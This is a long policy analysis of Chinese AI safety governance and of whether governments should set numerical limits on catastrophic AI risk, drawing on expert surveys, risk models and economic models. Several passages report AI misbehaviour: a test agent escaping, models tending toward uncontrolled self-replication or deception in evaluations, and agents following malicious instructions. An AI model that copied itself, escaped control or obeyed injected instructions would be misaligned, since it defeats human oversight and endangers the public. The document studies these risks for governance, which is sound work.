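Burnham's principle that humans must always control AI was already Chinese policy, and Chinese officials are better placed to enforce it. Companies generally have to register a generative AI service with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, before offering it to the public. More than 700 models had been registered by the end of 2025, according to China Briefing's *China's Draft Standard on AI Application Security Classification*. The CAC could therefore reject a model it considered too dangerous, which British ministers cannot do, but it has not published the level of catastrophic risk at which it would reject one. Chinese documents instead grade risks in words and call for red lines, mostly without specifying where they are.

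### Development and security

Chinese AI policy almost always pairs development with *anquan*, a word that means both "safety" and "security". A threat to *anquan* can be an AI system that escapes human control, a hacked database or a chatbot that criticizes the Communist Party. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) finds a growing belief among Western researchers that China worries about the same dangers they do, and urges caution about it.

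TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, which works under the CAC's guidance, tries to combine the two goals in its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026). The framework's principles give development and security equal weight, but then make innovation the first priority and the prevention of risk the starting point and ultimate aim. An official deciding whether to allow a useful model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe could cite these principles for either decision.

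Other documents deal with the pace of AI development and adoption. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, launched the AI Plus initiative, which aims for an adoption rate above 70% for AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and above 90% by 2030. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government think tank, argues in *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026) that industry can keep growing only if it builds a "safety core" into its development. In its proposals for the 2026–2030 five-year plan, the Communist Party aims to seize the "commanding heights" of AI applications and calls for better laws and ethical rules. The Global AI Governance Action Plan, which China released at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, encourages bold experimentation and asks governments to explore ways of grading AI risks.

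None of these documents sets a maximum acceptable risk. Their targets mostly concern how widely people use AI rather than how capable the best model is, so China could in principle meet them while holding back a dangerous frontier model. It would be harder for the United States to hold back such a model and still meet its goal of dominance.

### How the grades work

TC260 published the first version of its framework in 2024, the second in September 2025 and the third in September 2026. None is binding. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* compares the first version to a toolbox and the second to an instruction manual.

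Framework 2.0 introduced five grades of risk, which SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* lists. In July 2026 TC260 released a draft national standard with a method for grading AI applications. It had also issued a guide to AI emergencies in September 2025, described in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*, a newsletter from a Beijing organization that works on AI safety. The three schemes grade different things:

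| Scheme | What it grades | What decides the grade | Grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework 2.0 | Risks from AI | The setting, the system's level of intelligence, and the scale of its use | Low, moderate, considerable, major, extremely serious |
| Draft standard | AI applications | Probability and severity of harm | Low, general, relatively serious, major, extraordinarily major |
| Emergency guide | Incidents that have already happened | Importance of the affected service or data, business losses, harm to society | General, significant, major, especially major |

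The draft standard comes closest to a risk threshold, because it uses both probability and severity. But China Briefing's account of it includes no numerical range for any grade. A Chinese company deciding whether a harm is improbable enough for a lower grade therefore has no percentages to go by, unlike the officials who score risks for Britain's register.

The draft also gives an application the highest grade that any of its risks receives. This prevents a company from using several minor risks to offset a serious one, but the grade doesn't reflect how risks add up. An application with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster in each of the draft's five domains, which include cyber systems and the physical world, gets the same grade as one with that chance in only one domain.

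No grade automatically leads to a ban. Framework 2.0 leaves sector regulators to adapt the grades to their own industries. China Briefing says the new standard could later lead to stricter filing, assessment or licensing for applications with high grades. Such standards are usually recommended rather than mandatory, but regulators often use them to judge whether companies comply with binding laws, and state-owned enterprises may require their suppliers to follow them. A high grade could therefore raise a company's costs even if no official has decided that the risk is too great.

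CAICT has already graded models in a similar way. In November 2025 it published safety tests of 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, non-experts obtained working attack code in 32.7% of attempts in one set of tests. CAICT rated two models high risk, nine medium, three low and one "controllable". CAICT is a think tank and cannot ban a model, and a ban would have come too late because the developers had already published the weights. According to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, CAICT invited companies in 2026 to register for a new round of tests and offered certificates.

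The draft standard covers applications of AI, so it may also miss dangers that arise before a model is put to use. It is unclear whether an AI agent that escaped during testing, as OpenAI's did in the summer of 2026, would have a grade.

### Losing control of AI

Loss of control has become more prominent with each version of the framework. The first version mentioned AI that develops self-awareness beyond human control as an extreme scenario. The second added a principle about preventing loss of control. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) quotes an appendix that requires humans to "retain the final decision-making authority", and describes proposals for "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" in extreme situations. According to China Daily (2025), Wang Yingchun, a researcher at Shanghai AI Laboratory, wrote on the CAC's website that the framework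 aims to protect humanity's long-term survival.

The preface to Framework 3.0 treats the danger as closer, describing AI as already showing signs of improving itself at an accelerating rate. It calls for vigilance about whether the technology's speed and direction will exceed human control. In separate draft ethics guidelines, TC260 has made weaker human control one of five main risk categories, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Information Security Standardisation Technical Committee closes consultation on Ethical Security Guidelines*.

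These documents recommend safeguards, such as circuit breakers, without specifying how reliable they must be. A circuit breaker could meet the recommendation whether it fails to stop a runaway system one time in ten or one time in 10,000.

CAICT says more than TC260 about how much loss of control should matter compared with other dangers. Its November 2025 report ranks risks by severity, likelihood and the maturity of the technology. It gives loss of control "medium-low priority" because the harm, though very severe, is unlikely in the near term, but it still recommends long-term monitoring and technical preparation. Data leaks from chatbots get medium priority because they are less severe but happen often.

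This ranking is hard to defend without a numerical estimate. If the chance of losing control of an AI system next year were 1 in 100,000 and the result were a billion deaths, the expected toll would be 10,000 deaths, which is far worse than most data leaks. CAICT could reply that the real chance is much lower, or that officials can do more about leaks today. Both replies are reasonable, but the reader needs an estimate to assess either. The ranking also looked dated within a year, when TC260 described self-improving AI as a current trend.

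### Emergencies and the planned AI law

China's National Emergency Response Plan, which the State Council revised in early 2025, lists AI safety risks among the dangers that officials must prepare for. Brian Tse, Concordia AI's chief executive, pointed out in *Time* that the plan lists them alongside pandemics and cyberattacks. Like Britain's risk register, the plan is meant for disaster preparation, so it doesn't determine whether a company may take a risk.

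TC260's emergency guide gives companies more practical instructions. They should form response teams, hold drills, monitor their models, suspend a service if necessary and report significant incidents to regulators. The guide covers harmful content, data breaches and cyberattacks. Its example of the most serious level is large-scale AI misinformation that threatens national security. Concordia AI notes that the guide doesn't mention loss of control, but a company could still use these teams and reporting channels if an AI system escaped human control.

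China still has little legal basis for stopping a dangerous model. The article on AI that it added to its Cybersecurity Law in October 2025 commits the government to supporting research and improving its monitoring of risks, but creates no new duties for developers. The State Council announced plans for a comprehensive AI law in 2023, but legislators took it off their agenda for 2025. *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly bulletin from the law firm Merits & Tree, reported that in July 2026 the national planning agency wanted to speed up the law.

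The agency repeated this on November 3. China still has no single national law on AI, as Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) pointed out. The agency also promised safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (November 2026). AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), a roundup of press reports, found no timetable.

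Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences who led the drafting of a model AI law, has proposed giving the State Council legal power to temporarily suspend the development or deployment of specific high-risk technologies. He wants strict criteria to prevent abuse of this power, and those criteria would be a natural place to state a risk tolerance. If the law let officials act whenever AI "threatens human survival", they would have to decide case by case what counts as a threat, whereas developers would at least know what they had to disprove if the criterion were that independent experts put the yearly chance of extinction above 1 in a million. Zhou acknowledges that Chinese lawyers disagree about whether the country needs a comprehensive AI law.

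### The Shanghai framework's yellow and red lines

China's most developed system of red lines for frontier AI comes from outside the government. In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI* calls the country's first comprehensive framework for severe risks from general-purpose AI. The laboratory has state backing, but other developers don't have to follow the framework, which AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* describes as the laboratory's own strategy for reducing risk.

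A red line marks a risk the two organizations consider intolerable, and a yellow line is an early warning. They judge where a model stands by the environment in which people use it, the source of the threat, and the capability that would make the harm possible. The ability to guide a novice through making a pathogen therefore counts as more dangerous in a model that anyone can download than in one that only vetted scientists can use. Under a threshold based on capability alone, the two models would be rated the same.

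The lines divide models into three zones. Developers can deploy a model in the green zone routinely while monitoring it. In the yellow zone they need stronger safeguards and controlled deployment, and in the red zone they should suspend development, deployment or both. Unlike TC260's schemes, the framework attaches a consequence to its highest grade. But it sets the lines through scenarios and test results, not a maximum probability of catastrophe. Two experts could therefore agree on everything a model can do and still disagree about whether it is in the red zone.

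Its guiding principle, the "AI-45° Law", does not set an acceptable level of risk either. The name refers to the 45° line on a graph of safety against capability, along which the two should rise together. A developer could follow this line without showing that the risk at any point on it was acceptable.

The laboratory and Concordia AI tested more than 20 models in seven areas in 2025 and found none in the red zone. No model crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks or for conducting AI research without human control. Most stayed in the green zone for deception and self-replication, but some reasoning models were in the yellow zone. For persuasion and manipulation, most models were in the yellow zone.

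The result for biological and chemical risks was less clear, because the testers could not rule out that most models were in the yellow zone. Whether a developer then needs extra safeguards depends on who has the burden of proof. It can carry on as before if safeguards are required only once someone shows that a model has crossed the line, but most of the models tested would have needed them if they were required until someone showed that the model hadn't.

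Results also depend heavily on the test. In a separate study later that year, Shanghai AI Laboratory gave 21 models plausible reasons to copy themselves, such as a surge in demand or a cut in their computing resources. More than half showed a tendency toward uncontrolled self-replication. Those models are now old, and in August 2026 Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* newsletter reported that the indices on its separate risk-monitoring platform had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold.

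### The warning in Qiushi

In November 2026, the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, an essay on the challenges of global AI governance. In it, Qing Yuan (2026) wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an intelligence explosion AI could develop goals that differ from what humans expect and might even threaten human survival. The journal's website repeated the passage eleven days later in *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026). According to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (November 2026), Sheehan, a China specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, called the passage the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet.

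The essay isn't binding. It calls for "red lines" and for AI to remain under human control, but doesn't specify what would cross a line or how sure a developer must be of staying in control. It notes that countries disagree about where to draw ethical red lines on autonomous weapons, deepfakes and the use of data. It recommends that international cooperation start with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings and disaster relief, so agreement on the danger it calls most alarming would probably come late.

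The warning may partly serve a diplomatic purpose. The essay criticizes unnamed countries for export controls and exclusive clubs, and promotes the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China founded in Shanghai in 2026. A possible threat to everyone's survival would strengthen the case for such an organization. Chinese officials may still believe the warning.

Statements like this can become rules in China, sometimes quickly. Four months after releasing the first version of its framework, TC260 had drafted a list of the standards needed to carry it out, and by October 2025 some of those standards, which cover the labeling of AI-generated content, were in effect. But Sheehan and Singer think the main reason for China's binding AI rules so far has been to control politically sensitive content. Expert warnings about catastrophe have had less effect. In November 2025 an expert committee of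 the World Internet Conference, which the CAC organizes, proposed international procedures for suspending dangerous experiments and halting deployment, but the official summaries of the conference's main sessions barely mentioned AI.

The essay is therefore good evidence that Chinese officials can now discuss extinction openly, but weak evidence of how much risk the government would accept.

### Whether China is more cautious than the United States

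Some analysts think China is the more cautious of the two. Schaefer, in *Trivium China Weekly Recap*, points to tighter regulations, a willingness to slow model releases and a hard line on imports of Nvidia chips. She thinks these make sense if Beijing expects the race to last a decade and to depend on who sets the rules and uses AI best. A government with that view loses little by delaying a model for a few months.

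Chinese regulators intervene more often. Merits & Tree reports that the first phase of a CAC campaign in 2026 dealt with more than 14,000 AI products that broke the rules. Concordia AI's newsletter reported in September that the regulator had flagged risks from loss of control and from AI in biology, and that GLM-5.3, a new Chinese model, was coming out in stages. TC260 has also set up a working group on AI safety, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*.

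Sheehan and Singer, by contrast, concluded in 2025 that China gave more weight to development than to risk "in both rhetoric and practice". AI Frontiers found that none of the Chinese companies that made the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them, though it called compliance elsewhere patchy too. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, reports that agents based on DeepSeek's models were 12 times more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions. This is evidence of weak safeguards at one company, not of a government policy, but a regulator determined to limit catastrophic risk would presumably have required stronger safeguards before release.

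Both sides may be right, because they are looking at different risks. Chinese officials are stricter than American ones about what companies offer the Chinese public, especially on political topics. They are much more relaxed about open models, although these are harder to control. A group of Chinese legal scholars and industry experts explained in *Science* that the country's rules focus on AI services and exempt research and the open-source release of models. They also suggested more caution about frontier models because of the "extreme risks" of misuse.

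The export controls that China proposed in October 2026 follow the same pattern. They cover 23 AI technologies, and the commerce ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse. But AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026) reports that they exempt technology already public through open-source releases. A terrorist abroad can therefore download an open model and remove its safeguards, even though a Chinese developer may need to register a chatbot of similar ability before offering it in Shanghai.

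## Reasons for and against stating a number

None of the governments described so far has published a maximum acceptable probability of catastrophe from frontier AI, and they rarely explain why. The most important reason they could give is that nobody can estimate the risk well enough to compare it with a limit. Officials might also worry that a numerical limit would permit any harm below it, obscure the value judgments behind it, or encourage developers to produce low estimates. They might also worry that it would expose ministers to blame or hold back one country while others proceed.

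### Accepting a risk without stating it

But a government that doesn't state a number still has to decide how much risk to accept. Koessler and colleagues point out that companies "necessarily accept some level of risk" when they release a model. For example, a company might accept a 0.01% increase in the chance that someone acquires a biological weapon with the model's help. A government that could stop the release but doesn't accepts the same increase.

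In *Acceptable Risk*, a book from the early 1980s, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff and his colleagues argued that people choose between options, each with its own risks, costs and benefits, rather than accepting risks in isolation. On this view, no single probability is acceptable in every situation. For example, a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster is harder to justify if a two-week delay would remove most of the risk. This is a good argument against applying one number to every technology, but not against stating any number at all. A government still has to choose between allowing, delaying and blocking a release, and it can state how much risk it would accept in making that choice.

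A limit also helps if officials set it before they know the risk estimate. Suppose a developer has finished a model and announced a launch date, and then estimates the yearly risk of catastrophe at 1 in 500. Without a prior limit, the developer has a strong incentive to decide that risk is acceptable.

Koessler and colleagues add that risk thresholds let regulators treat different dangers consistently. Without them, a capability threshold for biology might correspond to a risk of 1 in 100,000 and one for hacking to a risk of 1 in 1,000, and nobody would notice. They concede that estimating the risks would reveal this even without a risk threshold. A risk threshold would also let developers choose their own safeguards, so regulators wouldn't have to prescribe measures that may soon be obsolete. But regulators would then need the expertise to check whether those safeguards work.

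### Estimates of AI catastrophe

Applying a risk threshold requires estimating the risk, and Koessler and colleagues consider the difficulty of doing so the main argument against thresholds. There have been few incidents to learn from, and researchers understand poorly why models fail. The relevant information is also split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which have intelligence about potential attackers.

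*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 experts from 37 countries on 24 kinds of AI risk, conducted between September and November 2025. For each risk in their field, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Over three rounds, they saw the other experts' ratings and reasons and could revise their own.

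Assuming companies and governments take no additional precautions, the experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030. The highest estimate was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities. Assuming "pragmatic and cost-effective" precautions, the experts lowered that estimate to 12%, but they put no risk below 5%.

Other estimates differ in both the definition of a catastrophe and its probability. Saeri and colleagues cite tournaments in which forecasters gave much lower probabilities for a much larger disaster. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, gave a personal estimate on social media. *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (Scribner, 2026) reported it along with a warning from other researchers at the company.

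| Who made the estimate | Event | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm to society, from dangerous capabilities | Late 2025 to late 2030 | 21.5% |
| Participants in forecasting tournaments | A larger catastrophe (over 800 million deaths in one tournament) | By 2030 | 0.01–0.35% |
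| Expert forecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, reported in 2023 | Human extinction from AI | This century | About 3% |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | AI kills all humans | Next decade | Above 10% |

The 21.5% includes outcomes that cause $100 billion in losses, so it is not the probability that AI will kill a million people. US agencies value preventing a death at $13 million, which makes a million deaths equal to $13 trillion, or 130 times the financial threshold. Saeri and colleagues raised that threshold from $10 billion after a pilot, because some of the risks already cause more than $10 billion in damage each year. An expert who added up five years of ordinary losses might therefore have reached $100 billion without imagining a sudden disaster.

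The experts may also be unusually worried, because some nominated themselves and each rated only risks in their own specialties. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that experts often give higher probabilities to extreme events than people with a record of accurate forecasts do. Their 95% confidence interval for dangerous capabilities, 16.9% to 26.4%, is narrow only because it describes the panel's average. Individual experts disagreed sharply about how likely the worst outcomes were.

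Differences in definition can't explain the whole gap between the estimates. Hubinger's figure is at least 28 times the highest tournament estimate for 2030, even though extinction is a more extreme event than 800 million deaths. Hubinger's longer period explains a little of the gap, but the figure is also more than three times the 3% that forecasters gave for the whole century. Hubinger also had the advantage of seeing the models of 2026, but a personal estimate without a published method is hard for others to check.

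### How a risk model produces a number

None of these figures is for a particular model, so they are of limited use in deciding whether to release one. A risk model tries to fill this gap by breaking a possible disaster into steps and estimating each one. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, did this for nine kinds of cyberattack, applying the approach set out in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. For ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies, the process went as follows:

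1. They described the attackers, their targets and the steps of an attack, using a standard catalogue of hackers' tactics. The attackers must succeed at every tactic in the scenario.
2. They estimated the risk without AI from case studies and data on past attacks, and had a cybersecurity expert review the result.
3. They chose two published tests of AI hacking ability and ranked tasks from each by difficulty.
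4. They asked nine cybersecurity experts how the risk would change if attackers had an AI system that could complete each task. Experts gave a best guess and a plausible range, discussed their answers, and then gave a second set.
5. A computer repeatedly drew values from each expert's ranges and combined them, which produced a range of possible yearly losses instead of a single figure.

The calculation at the center is simple:

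expected yearly loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 groups each make 20 attempts a year, that 5% of attempts succeed, and that each success causes $200,000 in losses. The expected loss is $20 million a year. If AI raises each of these four numbers by 50%, the expected loss rises about fivefold, to $101 million. Errors in the estimates multiply in the same way. If the true value of each number could be from half to twice its estimate, the true loss could be from a sixteenth of the estimated loss to 16 times as much.

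Murray and colleagues found that the AI systems of October 2025 increased the expected loss in seven of the nine scenarios. The number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage all contributed to the increase, and none consistently contributed the most. In all nine scenarios, the expected loss was higher with a future system that could complete every task than with the October 2025 systems.

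Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, with good reason. Human experts estimated the effect of AI for only one scenario. For the others, the team used a language model playing five different cybersecurity experts. When they compared the two methods on the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average. But their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower, and the resulting increases in total risk could differ by more than a factor of ten. In two scenarios, the simulated experts' estimates implied that AI reduced the risk, partly because their ranges were narrower than the baseline's and left out some of the most expensive attacks.

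A more basic problem for catastrophic risk is that the model produces an expected loss, which can hide a small chance of an enormous loss. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that people struggle to account for such extremes when estimating an average, and that decision-makers may prefer the probability that harm exceeds a given amount. A risk threshold requires that probability. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes a more suitable output, a family of curves that gives the probability of each level of harm and the confidence in that probability.

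Biological attacks are harder to model than ransomware. Anterola and colleagues divide an attack into stages and multiply the probabilities of completing each one, but don't assign values to the number of attacks or casualties. They expect AI to help less with physical steps than with planning, although automated laboratories could change that.

Even a rough model can make disagreements more useful by showing where they come from. If one expert estimates a risk at 1 in a million and another at 1 in 1,000, officials learn little from the two totals. But if the experts differ only on how many groups would attempt an attack, an intelligence agency might be able to narrow the gap. Nuclear regulators also began with sparse data and large uncertainties, and engineers improved the estimates over time.

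### Pricing disasters that have not happened

In August 2026, the political scientist Daniel Carpenter, with Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, proposed in *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* that the US government ask insurers to estimate the cost of AI catastrophes, as it already does for terrorism.

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress created a program in which the government and insurers share the cost of extreme terrorist attacks. Each year the Treasury describes an imaginary attack in detail and asks insurers what it would cost them. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists explode a hijacked cargo plane over data centers in Virginia while a cyberattack disables a large cloud provider. Insurers have to consider property damage, lost business and disability claims, and work out how much they and the government would each pay.

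All but the smallest participants have had to answer since 2017, and at least 90% do. The program costs $4 million to $7 million a year. In one exercise, an attack on nuclear power plants caused more than $240 billion in losses.

The exercise estimates what an attack would cost, but not how likely it is. A direct copy for AI would therefore help set the severity in a risk threshold, but not the probability. An earlier paper, *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025), proposes that one team write detailed scenarios and that underwriters, working independently, then estimate the probability and cost of each. This separation seems wise, because adding details to a story can make it seem more likely, even though each one makes it less probable.

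The main concern about adding up risk estimates is that the total leaves out disasters nobody has thought of. If underwriters assessed ten separate scenarios and gave each a yearly probability of 1 in 10,000, the chance of at least one happening would be about 1 in 1,000 a year. If those estimates were right, the true risk would be higher because the list would be incomplete. The total could therefore show that the risk is above a limit, but not that it is below one.

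An AI catastrophe could also be global and set off further disasters, unlike a bomb in one city. Carpenter and colleagues reply that insurers already estimate many of the same kinds of damage, and that terrorism seemed uninsurable in 2001. But insurers' estimates are credible partly because their own money is at stake, and an insurer that doesn't cover AI disasters would lose nothing by guessing badly. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) warns that insurers are currently backing away from AI. The proposal is still worth trying, though mainly as a way to estimate damage.

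### Deciding when estimates disagree

A government doesn't always need a precise estimate of a risk to apply a numerical limit. Suppose it sets a limit of 1 in a million a year for an AI disaster that kills 800 million people, a tenth of humanity. The lowest tournament estimate in the table is 0.01% over less than a decade, which is more than 1 in 100,000 a year. The highest tournament estimate for 2030 is 35 times the lowest, and Hubinger's is higher still. All of these estimates are above the limit, so officials would conclude that the risk is too high whichever forecasters they believed.

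They wouldn't have to agree on the exact limit either. According to a study that Koessler and colleagues cite, regulators accept a yearly probability of between 1 in 100 billion and 1 in a million for an accident killing 1,000 people. The limit for 800 million deaths would presumably be no higher than 1 in a million per year, so the estimates would exceed it too.

This doesn't prove that the true risk is too high, since the forecasters could all be wrong in the same direction. People have little practice distinguishing a 1 in 10,000 chance from a 1 in 10 million chance. The estimates also cover AI as a whole, so they don't show which model a government should stop.

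For a single model, the answer depends on where the limit falls. Suppose one panel estimates that releasing it would add 1 in 10,000 to the yearly risk of a catastrophic attack, and another estimates 1 in 100:

| Limit | Result |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | The model fails on both estimates |
| 1 in 1,000 | It passes on the first and fails on the second |
| 1 in 50 | It passes on both |

In the middle case, officials could average the estimates, weighting each panel by how much they trust it. If they gave the pessimists a weight of only 10%, the average would be about 1 in 900, and the model would still fail. It would pass only if that weight were below about 9%. Such an average depends mostly on the highest estimate, so officials who want to approve the model need a good reason to give that estimate so little weight.

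Governments can also compare safeguards without knowing the total risk. If a filter halves the chance that an attack succeeds and changes nothing else, it halves the risk, whether there are five attempts a year or five hundred.

Unreliable estimates are therefore a strong reason not to approve models automatically whenever an estimate falls below a limit, but a much weaker reason not to publish a limit.

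### Low estimates and hidden values

Even with better science, companies would still have an incentive to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues warn that companies could exploit the uncertainty to get the result they want, "with an added veneer of plausibility". They could do this without an obvious lie. If an attack has five stages and a developer understates the chance of completing each one by 20%, the estimated chance of the whole attack succeeding falls by about two-thirds.

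One remedy is to have different outside assessors estimate each stage, so that none of them controls the total. Another is to make someone pay for a bad estimate. Gabriel Weil, in AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026), suggests requiring developers to carry liability insurance, so that insurers would lose their own money if they underestimated the risk. Capability thresholds can also be gamed, because a developer can test its model half-heartedly. Most rules have this weakness, so officials could not reject every rule that has it without giving up most of their options.

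A number can also make a moral choice look like a technical one. Whoever sets a limit has to decide how much weight to give future generations and how cautious to be about uncertain harm, and the number alone doesn't show how they decided. But officials can publish their reasons with the number, and they can set limits that reflect concerns other than the total number of deaths. US oil and gas facilities, for example, have to meet stricter risk limits near schools, hospitals and prisons. A rule requiring "appropriate" safeguards involves the same moral choices but leaves them to whoever applies it.

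In frontier AI, the developer usually decides how much risk is acceptable. The risk scholars Eirik Abrahamsen and Terje Aven have argued that public authorities, not industry, need to set acceptance criteria. Koessler and colleagues cite them in making the same case for AI.

Aven has also criticized the way organizations use such criteria, because managers may concentrate on meeting the limit instead of finding the best solution. If the limit is 1 in 100,000 and a model's risk is 1 in 110,000, the rule gives its developer no reason to buy a cheap safeguard that would reduce the risk to 1 in a million. This is a defect of a limit used on its own, and British regulators deal with it through the duty to reduce risk to a level as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). Critics consider that duty vague and say it can stifle innovation.

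### Blame and competition

Ministers have a more personal reason not to publish a limit. Suppose they allow a model because they are 90% confident that its yearly risk of causing a catastrophe is 1 in 100,000, and give a 10% chance to a rival estimate of 1 in 100. If the catastrophe happens in the first year, the probability that the rival estimate was right rises from 10% to 99%. The public would reasonably conclude that ministers had trusted the wrong experts, and a published limit would make the mistake easy to describe.

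This explains why politicians might avoid numbers, but it isn't a reason for the public to want them to. Voters would probably blame the government for a catastrophe anyway. If ministers had published their limit and the estimates they relied on, people could have objected before the model's release.

Finally, a government may fear that a limit would slow its own developers while foreign ones carried on. Scribner describes this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone gains if everyone slows down but a company that pauses alone risks falling behind. Competition may justify accepting more risk, but a government that believes this can publish a looser limit instead of none. It could also state how much risk it would accept if its rivals agreed to the same terms, which would give the governments a definite proposal to negotiate over.

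## How much catastrophic risk could the benefits of speed justify?

A government that decides to publish a limit still has to choose its value. The main argument for a loose limit is that slow progress also does harm, because people die of diseases that AI might have cured and stay poorer than they need to be. The FRONTIER Act's balancing test would weigh the benefits of faster progress against the risk, but it prescribes no method for doing so. Economists and philosophers have tried to work out how much risk the benefits could justify, mostly for the extreme case of human extinction.

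### The simplest rule

Suppose a government can either adopt a technology now or reject it forever. Life without the technology is worth V0, and life with it is worth V1, which is larger. Adopting it carries a one-time probability p that everyone dies, an outcome worth zero. The expected value of adopting is then (1 − p) × V1, which is greater than V0 as long as

p < 1 − V0/V1

The highest acceptable risk is about 1% if the technology makes life 1% more valuable, and 50% if it doubles the value of life. At these break-even points, adopting the technology is no better than rejecting it. This rule leaves out the option of waiting until the technology is safer.

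### What wealth and longer lives can justify

To use the rule, a government needs to know how much better AI could make life. *The A.I. Dilemma*, by the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023; published in *American Economic Review: Insights* in 2024), starts from what Americans will pay to avoid small risks of death, which puts the value of a year of life at about $250,000. Average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth about six times what the average person consumes in it.

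Life is worth more to people as they become richer, and how much more depends on how quickly extra money loses its value to them. Economists describe this with a number called gamma. When a person's consumption doubles, an extra dollar is worth half as much to them if gamma is 1, a quarter as much if gamma is 2, and an eighth as much if gamma is 3.

When gamma is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, so well-being has no upper limit. When gamma is higher than 1, it does have one. If a year of average American life counts as 6, then with a gamma of 2 no amount of money can raise it above 7. The simple rule then allows a risk of at most 1 − 6/7, or 14%, even in exchange for infinite wealth. Applying the rule to a one-time jump in everyone's consumption gives:

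| Consumption multiplied by | Highest risk, gamma = 1 | Gamma = 2 | Gamma = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 8% | 6% |
| 10 | 28% | 13% | 8% |
| 55 | 40% | 14% | 8% |
| Infinity | 100% | 14% | 8% |

Jones builds two fuller models. In the first, AI makes the economy grow by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of causing extinction, and society chooses how long to run it. Another year of AI is worth 10% of consumption. Lives are worth six times consumption, so a 1% chance of losing them is an expected loss of 6% of consumption. As people get richer, their lives become more valuable relative to their consumption, so the expected loss rises, and society should stop running the AI when it reaches 10%.

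With a gamma of 1, society should stop after 40 years, when consumption has risen 55-fold and the total risk of extinction has reached 33%. With a gamma of 2, it should stop after four and a half years, when consumption is 57% higher and the total risk is 4%. With a gamma of 3, the total risk is 2% when society should stop. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the cost is 12% from the start, and society should never run the AI.

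In the second model, the risk of extinction occurs once, when society adopts AI. Without AI, the economy would still grow by 2% a year. Jones finds these limits on the acceptable risk:

| What AI achieves | Gamma close to 1 | Gamma = 2 | Gamma = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth a year | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Infinite consumption immediately | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| 10% growth and half the death rate | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |

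The last row has much higher limits because extra years of life don't lose value the way extra dollars do. In the model, halving the death rate raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, which directly offsets a chance that everyone dies early.

Jones calls the yearly risks in the first model "completely made up" and aims to show what the answer depends on, not to recommend a number. Economists mostly use a gamma above 1. If they are right, the case for accepting a large risk of extinction depends on advances in medicine, not on wealth. A government seeking speed for economic growth could justify a risk of a few percent at most, and only for a technology that made growth five times as fast.

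Even a risk below the limit may be too high if it would cost little to reduce. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, points out that during the Covid-19 pandemic the United States gave up about 4% of its economic output to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. If preventing a death is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person. Spread over twenty years, that is about 5% of national output a year. How much a government should spend depends on how well the spending works, but in most of the scenarios Jones modeled, spending at least 1% of output a year (roughly $300 billion for the United States) was justified even without counting future generations.

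### Whether to proceed and when

Waiting can also reduce the risk, but it postpones the benefits. Jones acknowledges that delay may be the best choice while the risk is still falling, but leaves that option out of the model in *The A.I. Dilemma*. Houlden's 2024 extension of the model adds it. After Houlden corrected an error in the code, the results favored a pause in some cases where the original results hadn't.

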